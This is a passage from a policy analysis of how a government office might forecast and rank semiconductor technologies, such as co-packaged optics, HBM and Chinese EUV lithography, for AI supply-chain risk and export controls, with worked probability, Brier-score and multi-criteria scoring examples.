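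The experts broadly agreed that nothing was likely to replace CMOS directly within ten years, though some thought a replacement plausible after that. Several of them assessed carbon-nanotube transistors, negative-capacitance transistors, and transistors made from two-dimensional materials. They thought about $100 million would be enough to demonstrate each one working alongside an older CMOS process. Proving that each could be a commercial product would take about $1 billion, because researchers would need full-size production equipment to measure how much the devices vary and how many work.

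Morgan equates the $100 million demonstration with a technology readiness level of 5 or 6. NASA developed this scale, which runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (technology proven in operation). On these estimates, most of the spending is still to come at level 6, even though that is two-thirds of the way up the scale. The scale also doesn't account for price or competition. Many of the experts objected to the pilot's own stages of development because successful chip technologies have often reached the market by less direct routes.

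Research papers can be misleading too. The tunnel transistor was once a leading candidate to replace CMOS because simulations suggested it would be faster and use less energy. Real devices improved only slightly, since small variations in the material spoil the effect and preventing them is expensive. An office that counted papers while interest was high would probably have ranked the tunnel transistor near the top.

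In *Semiconductors*, Ahn, Combemale and colleagues took about 3,500 articles published in a circuits journal between 2012 and 2022 and recorded by hand what kind of institution wrote each one and which production technology it used. From 2017 to 2022, the share of US-based papers using advanced production technology fell significantly, while foreign researchers gained more access to it. These data are useful for judging which country could turn an invention into a product, but they offer little help in predicting which invention will succeed, and they cover only one journal.

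Patents have similar weaknesses. They show where companies are spending on research, but a company may patent an idea to block a competitor and never use it. The NNCTA found that data on production are mostly private, so an office has the most public evidence at the research stage, when it is least able to predict which technologies will become foundational.

Morgan calls the interview results preliminary and warns that experts are routinely overconfident about the future. The summary gives the experts' main judgement as "unlikely", without a number. One expert might mean 5 per cent and another 30 per cent, so nobody could properly grade their judgements in 2033.

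Even so, the pilot provides good reason to fund research on technologies that are unlikely to succeed. Ahn and colleagues estimate that better chips have historically brought the US economy between $600 billion and $1 trillion in benefits a year. Suppose ten candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of success. Demonstrating all ten would cost about $1 billion and give a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. That chance would be lower if the candidates share an obstacle, such as a material that is hard to make evenly, but the spending would still look worthwhile because the possible benefit is so large.

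### Co-packaged optics in 2026

Co-packaged optics is already on sale, so company plans and orders are a better source of information about it than papers. Nvidia's plans for its first products have proved fairly accurate. The company promised Quantum-X switches for early 2026 and Spectrum-X switches for the second half of the year. Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics* reports that the cloud company Lambda had Quantum-X in production use in June. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026), by late July Nvidia was shipping Spectrum-X to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping limited numbers of a rival switch.

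A larger step, using co-packaged optics to link graphics processors directly across racks, is already delayed. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company presented such systems for its Rubin Ultra and Feynman generations in March. By July, SemiAnalysis analysts expected a production-ready version no earlier than Feynman, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028*. The delay matters because TrendForce, in its *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026), expects most of the growth to come from these links.

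A roadmap also leaves out how many customers will buy, and a technology can be at the top of the readiness scale while having hardly any of the market. Kim, in *Nvidia Executive Is Bullish on CPO Rollout, Seemingly Refuting SemiAnalysis Narrative*, asked an Nvidia executive whether co-packaged optics would reach 10 to 20 per cent of AI servers. The executive was enthusiastic but gave no figure. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Compute Architecture Paves the Way for Scale-Up Optical Interconnects* (2026) puts the technology's share of optical modules in AI data centres at about 0.5 per cent in 2026 and projects that it could reach 35 per cent by 2030, which would require the share to nearly triple every year.

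Investment in suppliers looks more encouraging. Nvidia has invested $2 billion each in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent and secured priority access to their products. But pluggable and near-packaged optics also need lasers, so these investments are better evidence for optical links in general than for co-packaged optics.

Standards and customers' preferences currently favour near-packaged optics. Meta and Microsoft are developing an open standard that supports it, and so are Alibaba and Tencent in China. TrendForce explains that near-packaged optics is easier to repair and lets customers buy from several suppliers. SemiAnalysis' *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* also lists reliability and bargaining power with equipment makers among buyers' main concerns. Small and medium-sized cloud companies are keener on Nvidia's complete co-packaged systems, but much of the world's frontier training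 runs on the largest companies' machines. However, Nvidia names Meta and Microsoft among the companies interested in its co-packaged switches.

Pluggable modules, the older technology, are improving too. They still dominated a large optics trade show in September, according to *CIOE 2026 reveals the harder race behind AI optical interconnects* (DIGITIMES, 2026). *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (DIGITIMES, 2026) suggests that XPO, a denser pluggable design, could reach mass production before co-packaged optics. *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* (James, 2026) reports that analysts expect near-packaged products to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

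The last indicator is whether existing factories can make the technology. TSMC packages Nvidia's optical engines with methods that compete with AI accelerators for already scarce capacity. Manufacturing yields were still inconsistent in June, according to *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it* (Liu, 2026). Yield is a serious problem because one switch contains many engines. If a switch needs 32 engines and each has a 99 per cent chance of working, only about 72 per cent of switches will work without repairs.

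Production forecasts reflect these difficulties. *NPO, Riding the Wind* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Morgan Stanley expected suppliers to ship 6 to 7 million optical engines in 2027, while the market expected 20 to 30 million. In December, EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028* reported that TrendForce expected 2028 shipments to be roughly 18 times the 2027 level. Dividing 62.9 million by 18 gives only about 3.5 million engines in 2027, even with near-packaged ones included. The firms may count engines differently, but forecasts that repeatedly put very fast growth a year away deserve some suspicion.

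The 2028 figure also depends on a change in manufacturing. Factories now position many optical parts while monitoring a live light signal. TrendForce estimates that making 62.9 million engines this way would take about 1,500 machines. A simpler method without live adjustment might need only 12 in ideal conditions. An office could learn a lot by checking in 2027 which method suppliers use.

### From a base rate to a probability

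Before weighing this evidence, an office should find a base rate, the share of similar past cases that succeeded. Suppose it looks up 20 earlier data-centre technologies that a leading supplier had announced as products, and three of them reached half of their market within about five years. The base rate is then 15 per cent. These figures are invented, and compiling real ones would be a good use of an analyst's time.

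The office then asks how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the forecast were going to come true than if it were not. The answer is called a likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The ratios below are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

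| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.18 | 15% |
| Nvidia shipped its first switches roughly on schedule | 2 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Nvidia invested $4 billion in laser makers | 1.2 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Yields are uneven, the graphics-processor links have slipped, and large buyers favour near-packaged optics | 0.4 | 0.17 | 14% |
| TrendForce forecasts an 18-fold rise in engine shipments in 2028 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 20% |

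The fourth row combines three setbacks because they overlap. Large buyers prefer near-packaged optics partly because co-packaged switches are hard to make and repair, so a separate ratio for each setback would count the same problem more than once.

The evidence raises the estimate only from the base rate of 15 per cent to 20 per cent, because the good and bad news largely cancel out. The base rate matters more. With a base rate of 5 per cent, the same evidence would give an estimate of 7 per cent, and with a base rate of 30 per cent, it would give 38 per cent. An analyst with more time would therefore do better to research past technologies than to read more news about this one.

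The estimate also depends on whether users could replace the technology. Some operators could go back to pluggable modules if they lost co-packaged optics. Links between graphics processors in different racks would be harder to replace because copper cables at the latest speeds work over less than a metre, though near-packaged optics might serve. If there is a 40 per cent chance that users could not replace the technology within a year, the probability that it becomes foundational by 2030 is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent.

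### Grading the forecast

In early 2031 the office can grade its 20 per cent forecast with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The last column of the table shows what each forecast's average score would be if the true chance were 20 per cent.

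| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The 20 per cent forecast has the best average score, so analysts gain nothing by exaggerating to get attention or by playing safe. But the 60 per cent forecast would score best if the event happened, so a single result could make a poor forecaster look skilled. The office needs dozens of forecasts before it can learn much from the average. It should also compare its average with the score from always using the base rate, because if the two are the same, its analysts' work on the indicators has not improved the forecasts.

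An office that has to improve its methods needs answers before 2031, so it can add questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether suppliers will ship at least 30 million optical engines in 2028, or whether Nvidia will ship co-packaged links between graphics processors by the end of 2028.

### The 2018 list of emerging technologies

An earlier US government attempt can be checked, at least roughly. In its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on 14 categories of technology, with 46 examples. "Stacked Memory on Chip" was one of two examples under microprocessors, and "AI chipsets" appeared under artificial intelligence. BIS called the list representative and gave no dates or probabilities, so it was not a proper forecast.

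One fair test is whether BIS has since used section 1758 to control something that a category clearly describes. The register of these controls that BIS publishes gives the following result:

| Result | Categories |
|---|---|
| Hit (3) | Biotechnology; artificial intelligence; additive manufacturing |
| Too broad to score (5) | Microprocessors; quantum technology; hypersonics; advanced materials; surveillance |
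| Miss (6) | Navigation and timing; advanced computing; data analytics; logistics; robotics; brain-computer interfaces |

The artificial intelligence hit is weak. In January 2020 BIS controlled software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images, but other countries did not agree to adopt the control, and it expired in 2023. Some categories, such as quantum technology, are too broad. BIS controlled encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, but these methods run on ordinary computers, so whether they count depends on how broadly one reads "quantum information". The 2018 list also did not mention chemical ingredients or marine toxins, which account for 28 of the register's 46 multilateral controls.

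The register also leaves out two of the most important later controls, on AI chips in 2022 and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, because BIS imposed them by other routes. A second test, closer to the subject of this ranking, is whether each of the list's four chip entries came to be used in at least half of new frontier training compute. AI chipsets met that threshold, and so did stacked memory, if HBM counts despite sitting beside the processor rather than on it. Memory-centric logic, which does calculations close to where the data are stored, did not meet it. "Systems-on-Chip" is too broad to score, since they were already common in phones in 2018.

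Two of the four picks were right, but neither took much foresight. Nvidia had been putting HBM in data-centre accelerators since 2016. The list did not mention advanced packaging, which has been scarce since 2023 and was for a time the main bottleneck for accelerators. The categories may not have come from forecasting, since *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control* (2018) notes that they largely match those in a Defense Department report on China from the same year.

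Naming stacked memory early did not lead to early action either, since the control on HBM came six years later. A short forecast about HBM with a mandatory review date might have shortened that delay, though a longer list would not have.

### When to study and when to control

An office that assesses a technology early can act more easily, but it has little information to act on. If it waits, it will know far more, but the technology may have spread and acting may be harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. By December 2024, for instance, American officials knew why high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mattered, but Chinese customers were able to buy millions of stacks before the export control took effect.

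Governments should set a different probability threshold for each kind of action. The National Network's five demonstrations cost an average of $800,000. Suppose a study of co-packaged optics costs the same and has a 5 per cent chance of leading officials to act sooner, which would be worth $500 million if the technology became foundational. If the probability of that is 8 per cent, the study's expected benefit is 0.08 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $2 million. The study is worth doing at any probability above about 3 per cent.

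An export control costs much more than a study. In an invented example, a control on co-packaged optics would bring $3 billion a year in security benefits if the technology became foundational and nothing if it did not, while costing American companies $500 million a year in either case. At an 8 per cent probability, the expected benefit is $240 million a year, so the control loses $260 million a year. It would break even at about 17 per cent. A control will nearly always need a much higher probability than a study, because it imposes its costs whether or not the technology succeeds.

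An early control could also make the technology less likely to succeed at home by removing customers who would have paid for its development. In this case, the control might also achieve little abroad, since Alibaba and Tencent already prefer near-packaged optics.

The best argument for controlling a technology early is that a rival may learn or stockpile it while officials wait. An office can reduce this risk by drafting the control as part of its study. It could work out a technical threshold, list the suppliers and choose a trigger for acting, such as two of the largest cloud companies ordering co-packaged links for their main training clusters. Officials could then issue a rule in weeks instead of years.

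Research funding is another early option. In *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy* (Lowry, 2024), Liesl Folks, who chaired a National Academies committee on defence chips, argues that the Defense Department should support new chip technologies early so that Americans own the inventions. Funding can be worthwhile even when a technology is too unlikely to become foundational to justify a control, because a failed project costs only the grant.

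An office can study optical links without predicting whether co-packaged optics will succeed. TrendForce expects pluggable modules to still be a $26 billion market in 2030, alongside $39 billion for the two newer designs. All three designs need lasers, many of them made on indium phosphide, a crystal that has been in tight supply since 2024. The office could start by mapping the makers of those lasers and crystals, and that work would keep most of its value whichever design becomes the most widely used.

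## Technologies the government has not been told about

Nearly all the evidence about co-packaged optics is public because its makers want customers. A ranking based on published information will miss other technologies that are kept secret, and how much an analyst can learn about those depends on who is hiding them.

A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes steps to protect, such as a factory's method for raising its yield. The company may lawfully keep it secret indefinitely, but officials can ask about it and can see its effects in the company's products and prices. An analyst may learn who holds the secret and what depends on it without learning how it works, and that is often enough to rank the technology.

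When a technology comes from domestic classified research, someone in the government already knows about it, but the analyst may not, because seeing the files requires a security clearance and a work-related reason. Better sharing between departments could help the analyst learn of it.

A rival government's concealed programme is much harder to study because analysts can't use requests or legal orders to get information about it. They have to rely on intelligence and on outward signs such as job advertisements, patents and purchases of parts.

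### Covering an item before anyone names it

An export rule that lists products by name will not cover any product its maker has not announced. A rule that sets a performance threshold, like those for AI accelerators, can cover unannounced products, but only in kinds of technology that officials have already thought of. For example, a limit on processing speed would not cover a new way of making photoresist.

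Officials can also presume that an unfamiliar item needs a licence until someone shows otherwise. BIS does this for some advanced logic chips. As Morrison Foerster explains, when a chip factory or packaging company handles such a chip for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, it must presume that the chip falls under the main control on AI accelerators. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The companies that know what the chip does must therefore provide the evidence, but makers of harmless chips have to do the paperwork too.

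### The 0Y521 holding category

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) created a set of temporary entries, known as 0Y521, for items that warrant export controls but would otherwise be classified as EAR99, the default for unlisted items. The Y is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and materials into 0C521.

The Commerce Department can add an item to its export control list if the item gives the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or if the department wants to control it for foreign policy reasons. The Departments of Defense and State must agree. Committees of industry engineers at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) review the draft rule. BIS then publishes the final rule without proposing it first, because it believes that advance notice to exporters would harm national security.

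Once the rule takes effect, exporters need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials judge each application on its merits. Companies can comment on the rule or ask BIS to change it, but they cannot use the normal appeals process.

The control lasts for one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has already proposed a matching control to the relevant international group. After three years, only the under secretary who heads BIS can extend it, by determining that an extension serves national security or foreign policy. Otherwise the item returns to EAR99.

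The software for analysing geospatial images that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled in January 2020 went through this whole cycle. The entry, which BIS still publishes, covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images. The software must also let users mark objects such as vehicles through a graphical interface, even out differences in colour, scale and rotation, train the network on the results, and find the same objects in other images.

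The control applies only to software with all four features, so a programmer could arguably have escaped it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands. The entry also names only one type of neural network. Within a year of the rule, researchers had shown that transformers, which the entry does not cover, could also analyse images.

The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that sets common export lists by consensus. The group did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and in 2021 it did not discuss the proposal enough to decide. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that BIS planned to try again at that year's meeting. The second extension ran out on 6 January 2023, and the list in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* shows no later date.

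That list describes only one other item, an epoxy designed to hide critical components from X-ray and terahertz imaging, and its control was due to end in November 2016. BIS therefore seems to have had no 0Y521 control in force by mid-2026.

When BIS created the 0Y521 category, some lawyers feared that the agency would use it too freely. Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* warned that a new product could go from EAR99 to a nearly worldwide licence requirement with little notice, which would give companies a reason to develop inventions abroad. BIS has used the category sparingly, so the fear of overuse looks exaggerated. It is hard to tell whether companies have moved development abroad, because the US government has no record of inventions they quietly develop there.

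A more basic limit of the category is that it helps officials act quickly only on technologies they have already found. BIS has to describe an item before controlling it, and exporters have no duty to report new items.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also privately notify a single company that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and that broader public rules often follow. A letter lets BIS restrict exports of a sensitive product without describing it publicly, but a competitor that has not received one can keep selling an equivalent.

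On 12 June 2026 the department used a letter far more broadly, telling the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied partly on the power in section 1758 to impose interim controls, and also on a rule about diversion to foreign military intelligence.

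Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted named organisations from the requirement, for Mythos 5 only, and a letter of 30 June withdrew the requirement entirely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic had just released the models, so their existence was already public. The new information was a reported way to bypass their safety controls, which could help users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another American company had alerted officials. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right because the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons.

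Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy Departments, S&P Global reports. A 0Y521 entry, however, needs the agreement of two other departments, and it applies to every exporter of the item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 once it knows which technical features of AI models concern it. If BIS issued a letter and soon followed it with a 0Y521 rule, it could act quickly and still get at least some review from other departments.

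### How officials obtain private information

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government compel companies to answer industrial surveys, as BIS did for mature-node chips. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a chipmaker, so the prison term is probably the stronger threat. The Act also limits publication of confidential answers.

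These surveys are the best tool for uncovering trade secrets, but they work only on companies within reach of American law, and the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Asking a company how much gallium it uses will produce a figure for gallium, while asking which inputs from a single supplier would stop its production within a month if cut off could reveal a material that no official has heard of.

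President Biden used the same Act in October 2023 to require AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which would have covered models they had not announced. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

Companies also reveal private information to BIS when they apply for export licences. An application describes the product, the buyer and the intended use, and export-control law restricts what officials may disclose from it. Applications are least useful for learning about EAR99 products, which seldom need a licence. The MATCH Act would add another confidential channel.

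Members of BIS's technical advisory committees hold security clearances, so they can discuss classified matters in closed meetings. They know their industries far better than most officials do, but they also work for companies that a new control might hurt. An engineer may therefore hesitate to mention an employer's next product.

The government sees some inventions early through patent applications, which the US patent office normally publishes only after 18 months. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects to publication, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation. In recent years around 6,000 orders have been in force.

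An office with access to those files could find inventions that public searches would miss. But the system covers only inventions for which someone has applied for a patent. Chipmakers keep much of their process know-how as trade secrets instead, because a patent would eventually reveal it to competitors.

### Companies' reasons to mislead

A company that tells the government about a promising product risks having it controlled, and one that discloses it too widely can lose trade secret protection. Companies seeking subsidies or investment, however, have an incentive to exaggerate their progress.

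Established suppliers may play down a rival to reassure their investors. In 2026 ASML's shares fell by about 10 per cent in two days, losing more than €60 billion in market value, after a report that China was building its own deep-ultraviolet machines (Euronext, 2026). *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, puts China about 15 years behind in extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. He may well be right, but Zeiss would benefit if investors believed him.

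ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. By May 2026 he was warning that tighter controls would push China to create competing tools, according to *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two statements are compatible, but the first calms investors and the second discourages new controls, so an analyst should look for evidence from people who gain nothing from either conclusion.

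### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to two people with knowledge of the project. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

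To keep the project secret, recruits worked under false names with matching identity cards. Huawei, which coordinates much of the effort, kept its teams apart so that few employees knew the project's full extent. Parts of the programme were still visible from outside.

| Outward sign | What it supported | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for chip experts working abroad | China wanted foreign expertise and would pay for it | A general effort to improve chipmaking |
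| In March 2025, "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers at a state optics institute in Changchun | Optics were still a problem | Work on older kinds of lithography |
| Eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, from a team under ASML's former head of light sources | Serious work on one difficult part | Research with no complete machine in prospect |
| Auctions of older ASML equipment in China, as late as October 2025 | A supply of parts to study or reuse | Factories maintaining machines they already had |

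Together these signs showed a large and well-funded effort, but not whether it had succeeded. Suppose an analyst in late 2025, before the Reuters report, gave a 10 per cent probability that China had a machine producing EUV light. If the hiring was 1.3 times as likely with such a machine as without one, the patents 1.5 times and the auctions 1.2 times, the estimate would rise only to about 21 per cent. Even that is too high, because the calculation treats the three signs as independent, and one research programme could have produced them all.

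The signs could not show how powerful the light was, how long the machine ran between failures or how accurately it aligned one layer with the next, all of which determine whether it can make chips at a reasonable cost. Reuters' sources did not settle these questions either. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, an editorial in a Dutch trade magazine, van Gerven (2025) called "prototype" a generous name for a factory-sized machine and pointed out that emitting EUV light is far from producing chips. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. Those 18 years are a poor forecast for Chinese engineers, who can learn from ASML's example, but they show how much work can remain after a machine first emits EUV light.

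In 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised with ASML the possibility that China had obtained one of its complete EUV machines. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any component specially designed for one, to China. A company document reviewed by Bloomberg lists 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some industry observers ridiculed the idea because each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation and support.

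An official could in principle visit all 340 machines. Tracing their parts would be much harder, especially parts from the 26 machines no longer in use. Reuters' sources said the project had obtained parts from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer.

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that taking apart a complete machine could speed up China's work on components and reveal some design choices. It would not give China the experience of making thousands of processes work together, or ASML's relationships with its suppliers. The Shenzhen project seems to have been trying to gain that experience by hiring ASML veterans, whom Reuters' sources considered essential. Analysts may therefore learn more about China's progress by tracking experienced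 engineers than by tracking parts.

China has since become more open about EUV. In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that Chinese machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source that it said contained 90 per cent Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production.

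The power figure is more informative than the share of Chinese parts. An ASML machine with a source of about 250 watts can process around 125 wafers an hour. With 15 watts, each exposure would take roughly 17 times as long, and output would fall to about ten wafers an hour. The share of Chinese parts is not very informative unless the company also identifies the tenth that is not Chinese, which could be the hardest to make. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the Financial Times found a similar problem in China's leading deep-ultraviolet machine, which uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

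In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) cites two South Korean professors who said that China's announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless, or to show results to the state and attract more funding. Analysts should therefore be as careful with a rival's public claims as with its secrecy.

### Scoring what nobody can see

One proposal is to score undisclosed technologies like any other item in the ranking. This can work if the office doing the ranking knows something about the technology. Suppose it scores each item from 1 to 10 on four criteria and adds the scores. For a secret new packaging material, a survey supports a 9 for the harm of losing it and an 8 for the time to replace it, but the other two scores are unknown, so its total could be anywhere from 19 to 37. An ordinary item on the same list totals 26.

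| How the office fills the two blanks | Total | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them empty | 17 | Below the ordinary item |
| Enters the lowest score, 1 | 19 | Below |
| Enters the midpoint, 5.5 | 28 | Above |
| Enters the highest score, 10 | 37 | Above |

A spreadsheet that adds up the columns treats an empty cell as zero, which is lower than any real item can score. The office would rank the material low for lack of information, and low-ranked items get little research, so the cells would probably stay empty. If the office entered the midpoint instead, any rumour could outrank a well-studied item of below-average importance.

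Recording the range, here 19 to 37, is better because it shows that the material might belong above or below the ordinary item, so finding the missing scores could change what the office does. If all four scores were missing, the range would be 4 to 40, the whole scale, which would not help the office rank the item, and a technology that nobody in the office has heard of would not have a row.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Few people can challenge a score based on classified reports or unnamed sources, whereas an estimate of TSMC's market share is open to anyone with better data. A wrong score could last for years, particularly if officials assume that whatever a rival hides must be important, since governments also hide failing projects.

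### Time, triggers and a classified annex

An office could reserve some of its analysts' time for leads that the ranking would miss, instead of scoring unknown technologies. If an office with 20 analysts set aside a tenth of their time, it could investigate 24 leads a year, spending one analyst-month on each. If one lead in 20 proved important, the office would have about a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. However, most leads would prove unimportant, so managers would cut the reserved time first when a minister wanted an urgent report.

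Trigger conditions take less work. The office decides in advance which events would start a full review, then watches for them. For Chinese EUV, one trigger could be a light source that runs at 100 watts or more for several weeks. Another could be a Chinese chipmaker ordering large numbers of the reflective blanks used to make EUV masks. A laboratory needs only a few blanks, so bulk orders would suggest preparation for production. The main suppliers are Japanese companies, which an allied government could ask about such orders.

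Triggers work only for programmes the office already suspects. A rival who knew the triggers could try to avoid setting them off, so the office should keep some of them secret. It should also write down what would lower its concern, such as the optics institute losing its funding. Otherwise, the reviews will only ever raise the estimate.

A classified annex would let analysts with clearances rank technologies using intelligence, secrecy orders and confidential survey answers. It would make the best use of what the government already knows, and it would have suited the Shenzhen project if intelligence agencies had sources inside the project. But the licensing officers and companies that use the public ranking might never see the annex, and the analysts who write it would face little criticism. Cleared reviewers from another department could help make up for the lack of criticism by grading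 the annex's forecasts with the Brier score and removing entries that no new evidence had supported for two years.

The three methods require different amounts of knowledge. An annex is worth creating only when an office has secret evidence to put in it, while an office needs only a suspicion to set triggers. Reserved time is the only method that could reveal a technology nobody suspected, so even a small office should keep some.

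## Combining the criteria into one ranking

An office that has scored its items on every criterion still has to rank those that score high on some criteria and low on others. Immersion lithography machines, for example, would take many years to replace, but their supply is fairly safe. Although China has already cut off gallium once, very little gallium goes into training AI models. To rank both on one list, the office needs a rule for how far a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another.

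### Four rules for combining scores

The simplest rule is the weighted sum:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an item's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights set how many points on one criterion make up for a point on another. If harm has a weight of 2 and the chance of loss has a weight of 1, an extra point of harm always makes up for two fewer points of chance. An item whose supply is almost impossible to lose can therefore rank first if losing it would do enough harm.

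Multiplying the scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but in proportion, so doubling one score cancels out halving another. A very low score pulls the whole result down, which suits criteria that only matter together, such as the harm from a disruption and the chance of one. Doubling every item's harm score leaves the ranking unchanged because it doubles every result. To give harm more influence, the office has to raise the harm score to a power, for instance by squaring it.

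Under the minimum rule, an item's lowest score is its final score, so high scores on other criteria can't make up for a low one. The rule suits conditions that must all hold. For example, an export control fails if the rival can make the item, however valuable the item is. But the rule ignores the other scores, so an item with scores of 3, 3 and 3 ties with one that has 3, 9 and 9.

The last rule is a series of pass-or-fail thresholds, like the two the EU uses for minerals. An item must pass every threshold, and scoring well above one doesn't make up for failing another. The order of the tests doesn't affect which items pass, but it does affect how long the work takes. For example, an office might have 1,000 items to assess. Checking market shares takes an hour per item and a tenth of the items pass, while studying substitutes takes ten hours per item and half pass. If only items that pass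 the first test go on to the second, starting with market shares takes 2,000 hours and starting with substitutes takes 10,500.

In the example at the start, a lithography machine (9 for harm, 1 for chance) ranked above a power chip (5 for harm, 4 for chance) when the scores were added, but below it when they were multiplied. The chip also ranks higher if items are ranked by their lower score (4 against 1), and only the chip passes if the threshold is 3 on both criteria.

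### Seven items, four criteria

The scores below run from 1 to 10 and are illustrative. They are based on the evidence for each item, but another analyst could reasonably score most items a point or two higher or lower.

| Item | Harm to AI training | Harm to other products | Chance of loss | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 9 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| HBM | 9 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Advanced packaging | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
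| Immersion lithography | 5 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Gallium | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mature-node power chip | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Co-packaged optics | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Lithography scores only 5 for AI training because installed machines would keep running if deliveries stopped. The power chip is one supplier's version, like Nexperia's parts, so its chance of loss is higher than the 4 for a common power chip. Accelerators score above HBM and packaging on both chance of loss and time, because losing HBM or packaging would also stop accelerator production.

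The next table ranks the items in four ways, with the scores in brackets. The last column uses a mixed formula:

Expected loss = (harm to AI training + harm to other products) × chance × time

| Item | Sum, equal weights | Sum, AI training doubled | Product of all four | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 2 (23) | 1 (32) | 3 (360) | 1 (400) |
| HBM | 4 (20) | 2= (29) | 6 (189) | 3 (210) |
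| Advanced packaging | 5 (19) | 4 (27) | 4 (320) | 4 (200) |
| Immersion lithography | 1 (24) | 2= (29) | 2 (400) | 6 (130) |
| Gallium | 3 (21) | 5 (23) | 1 (480) | 2 (336) |
| Mature-node power chip | 6 (16) | 6 (18) | 5 (192) | 5 (144) |
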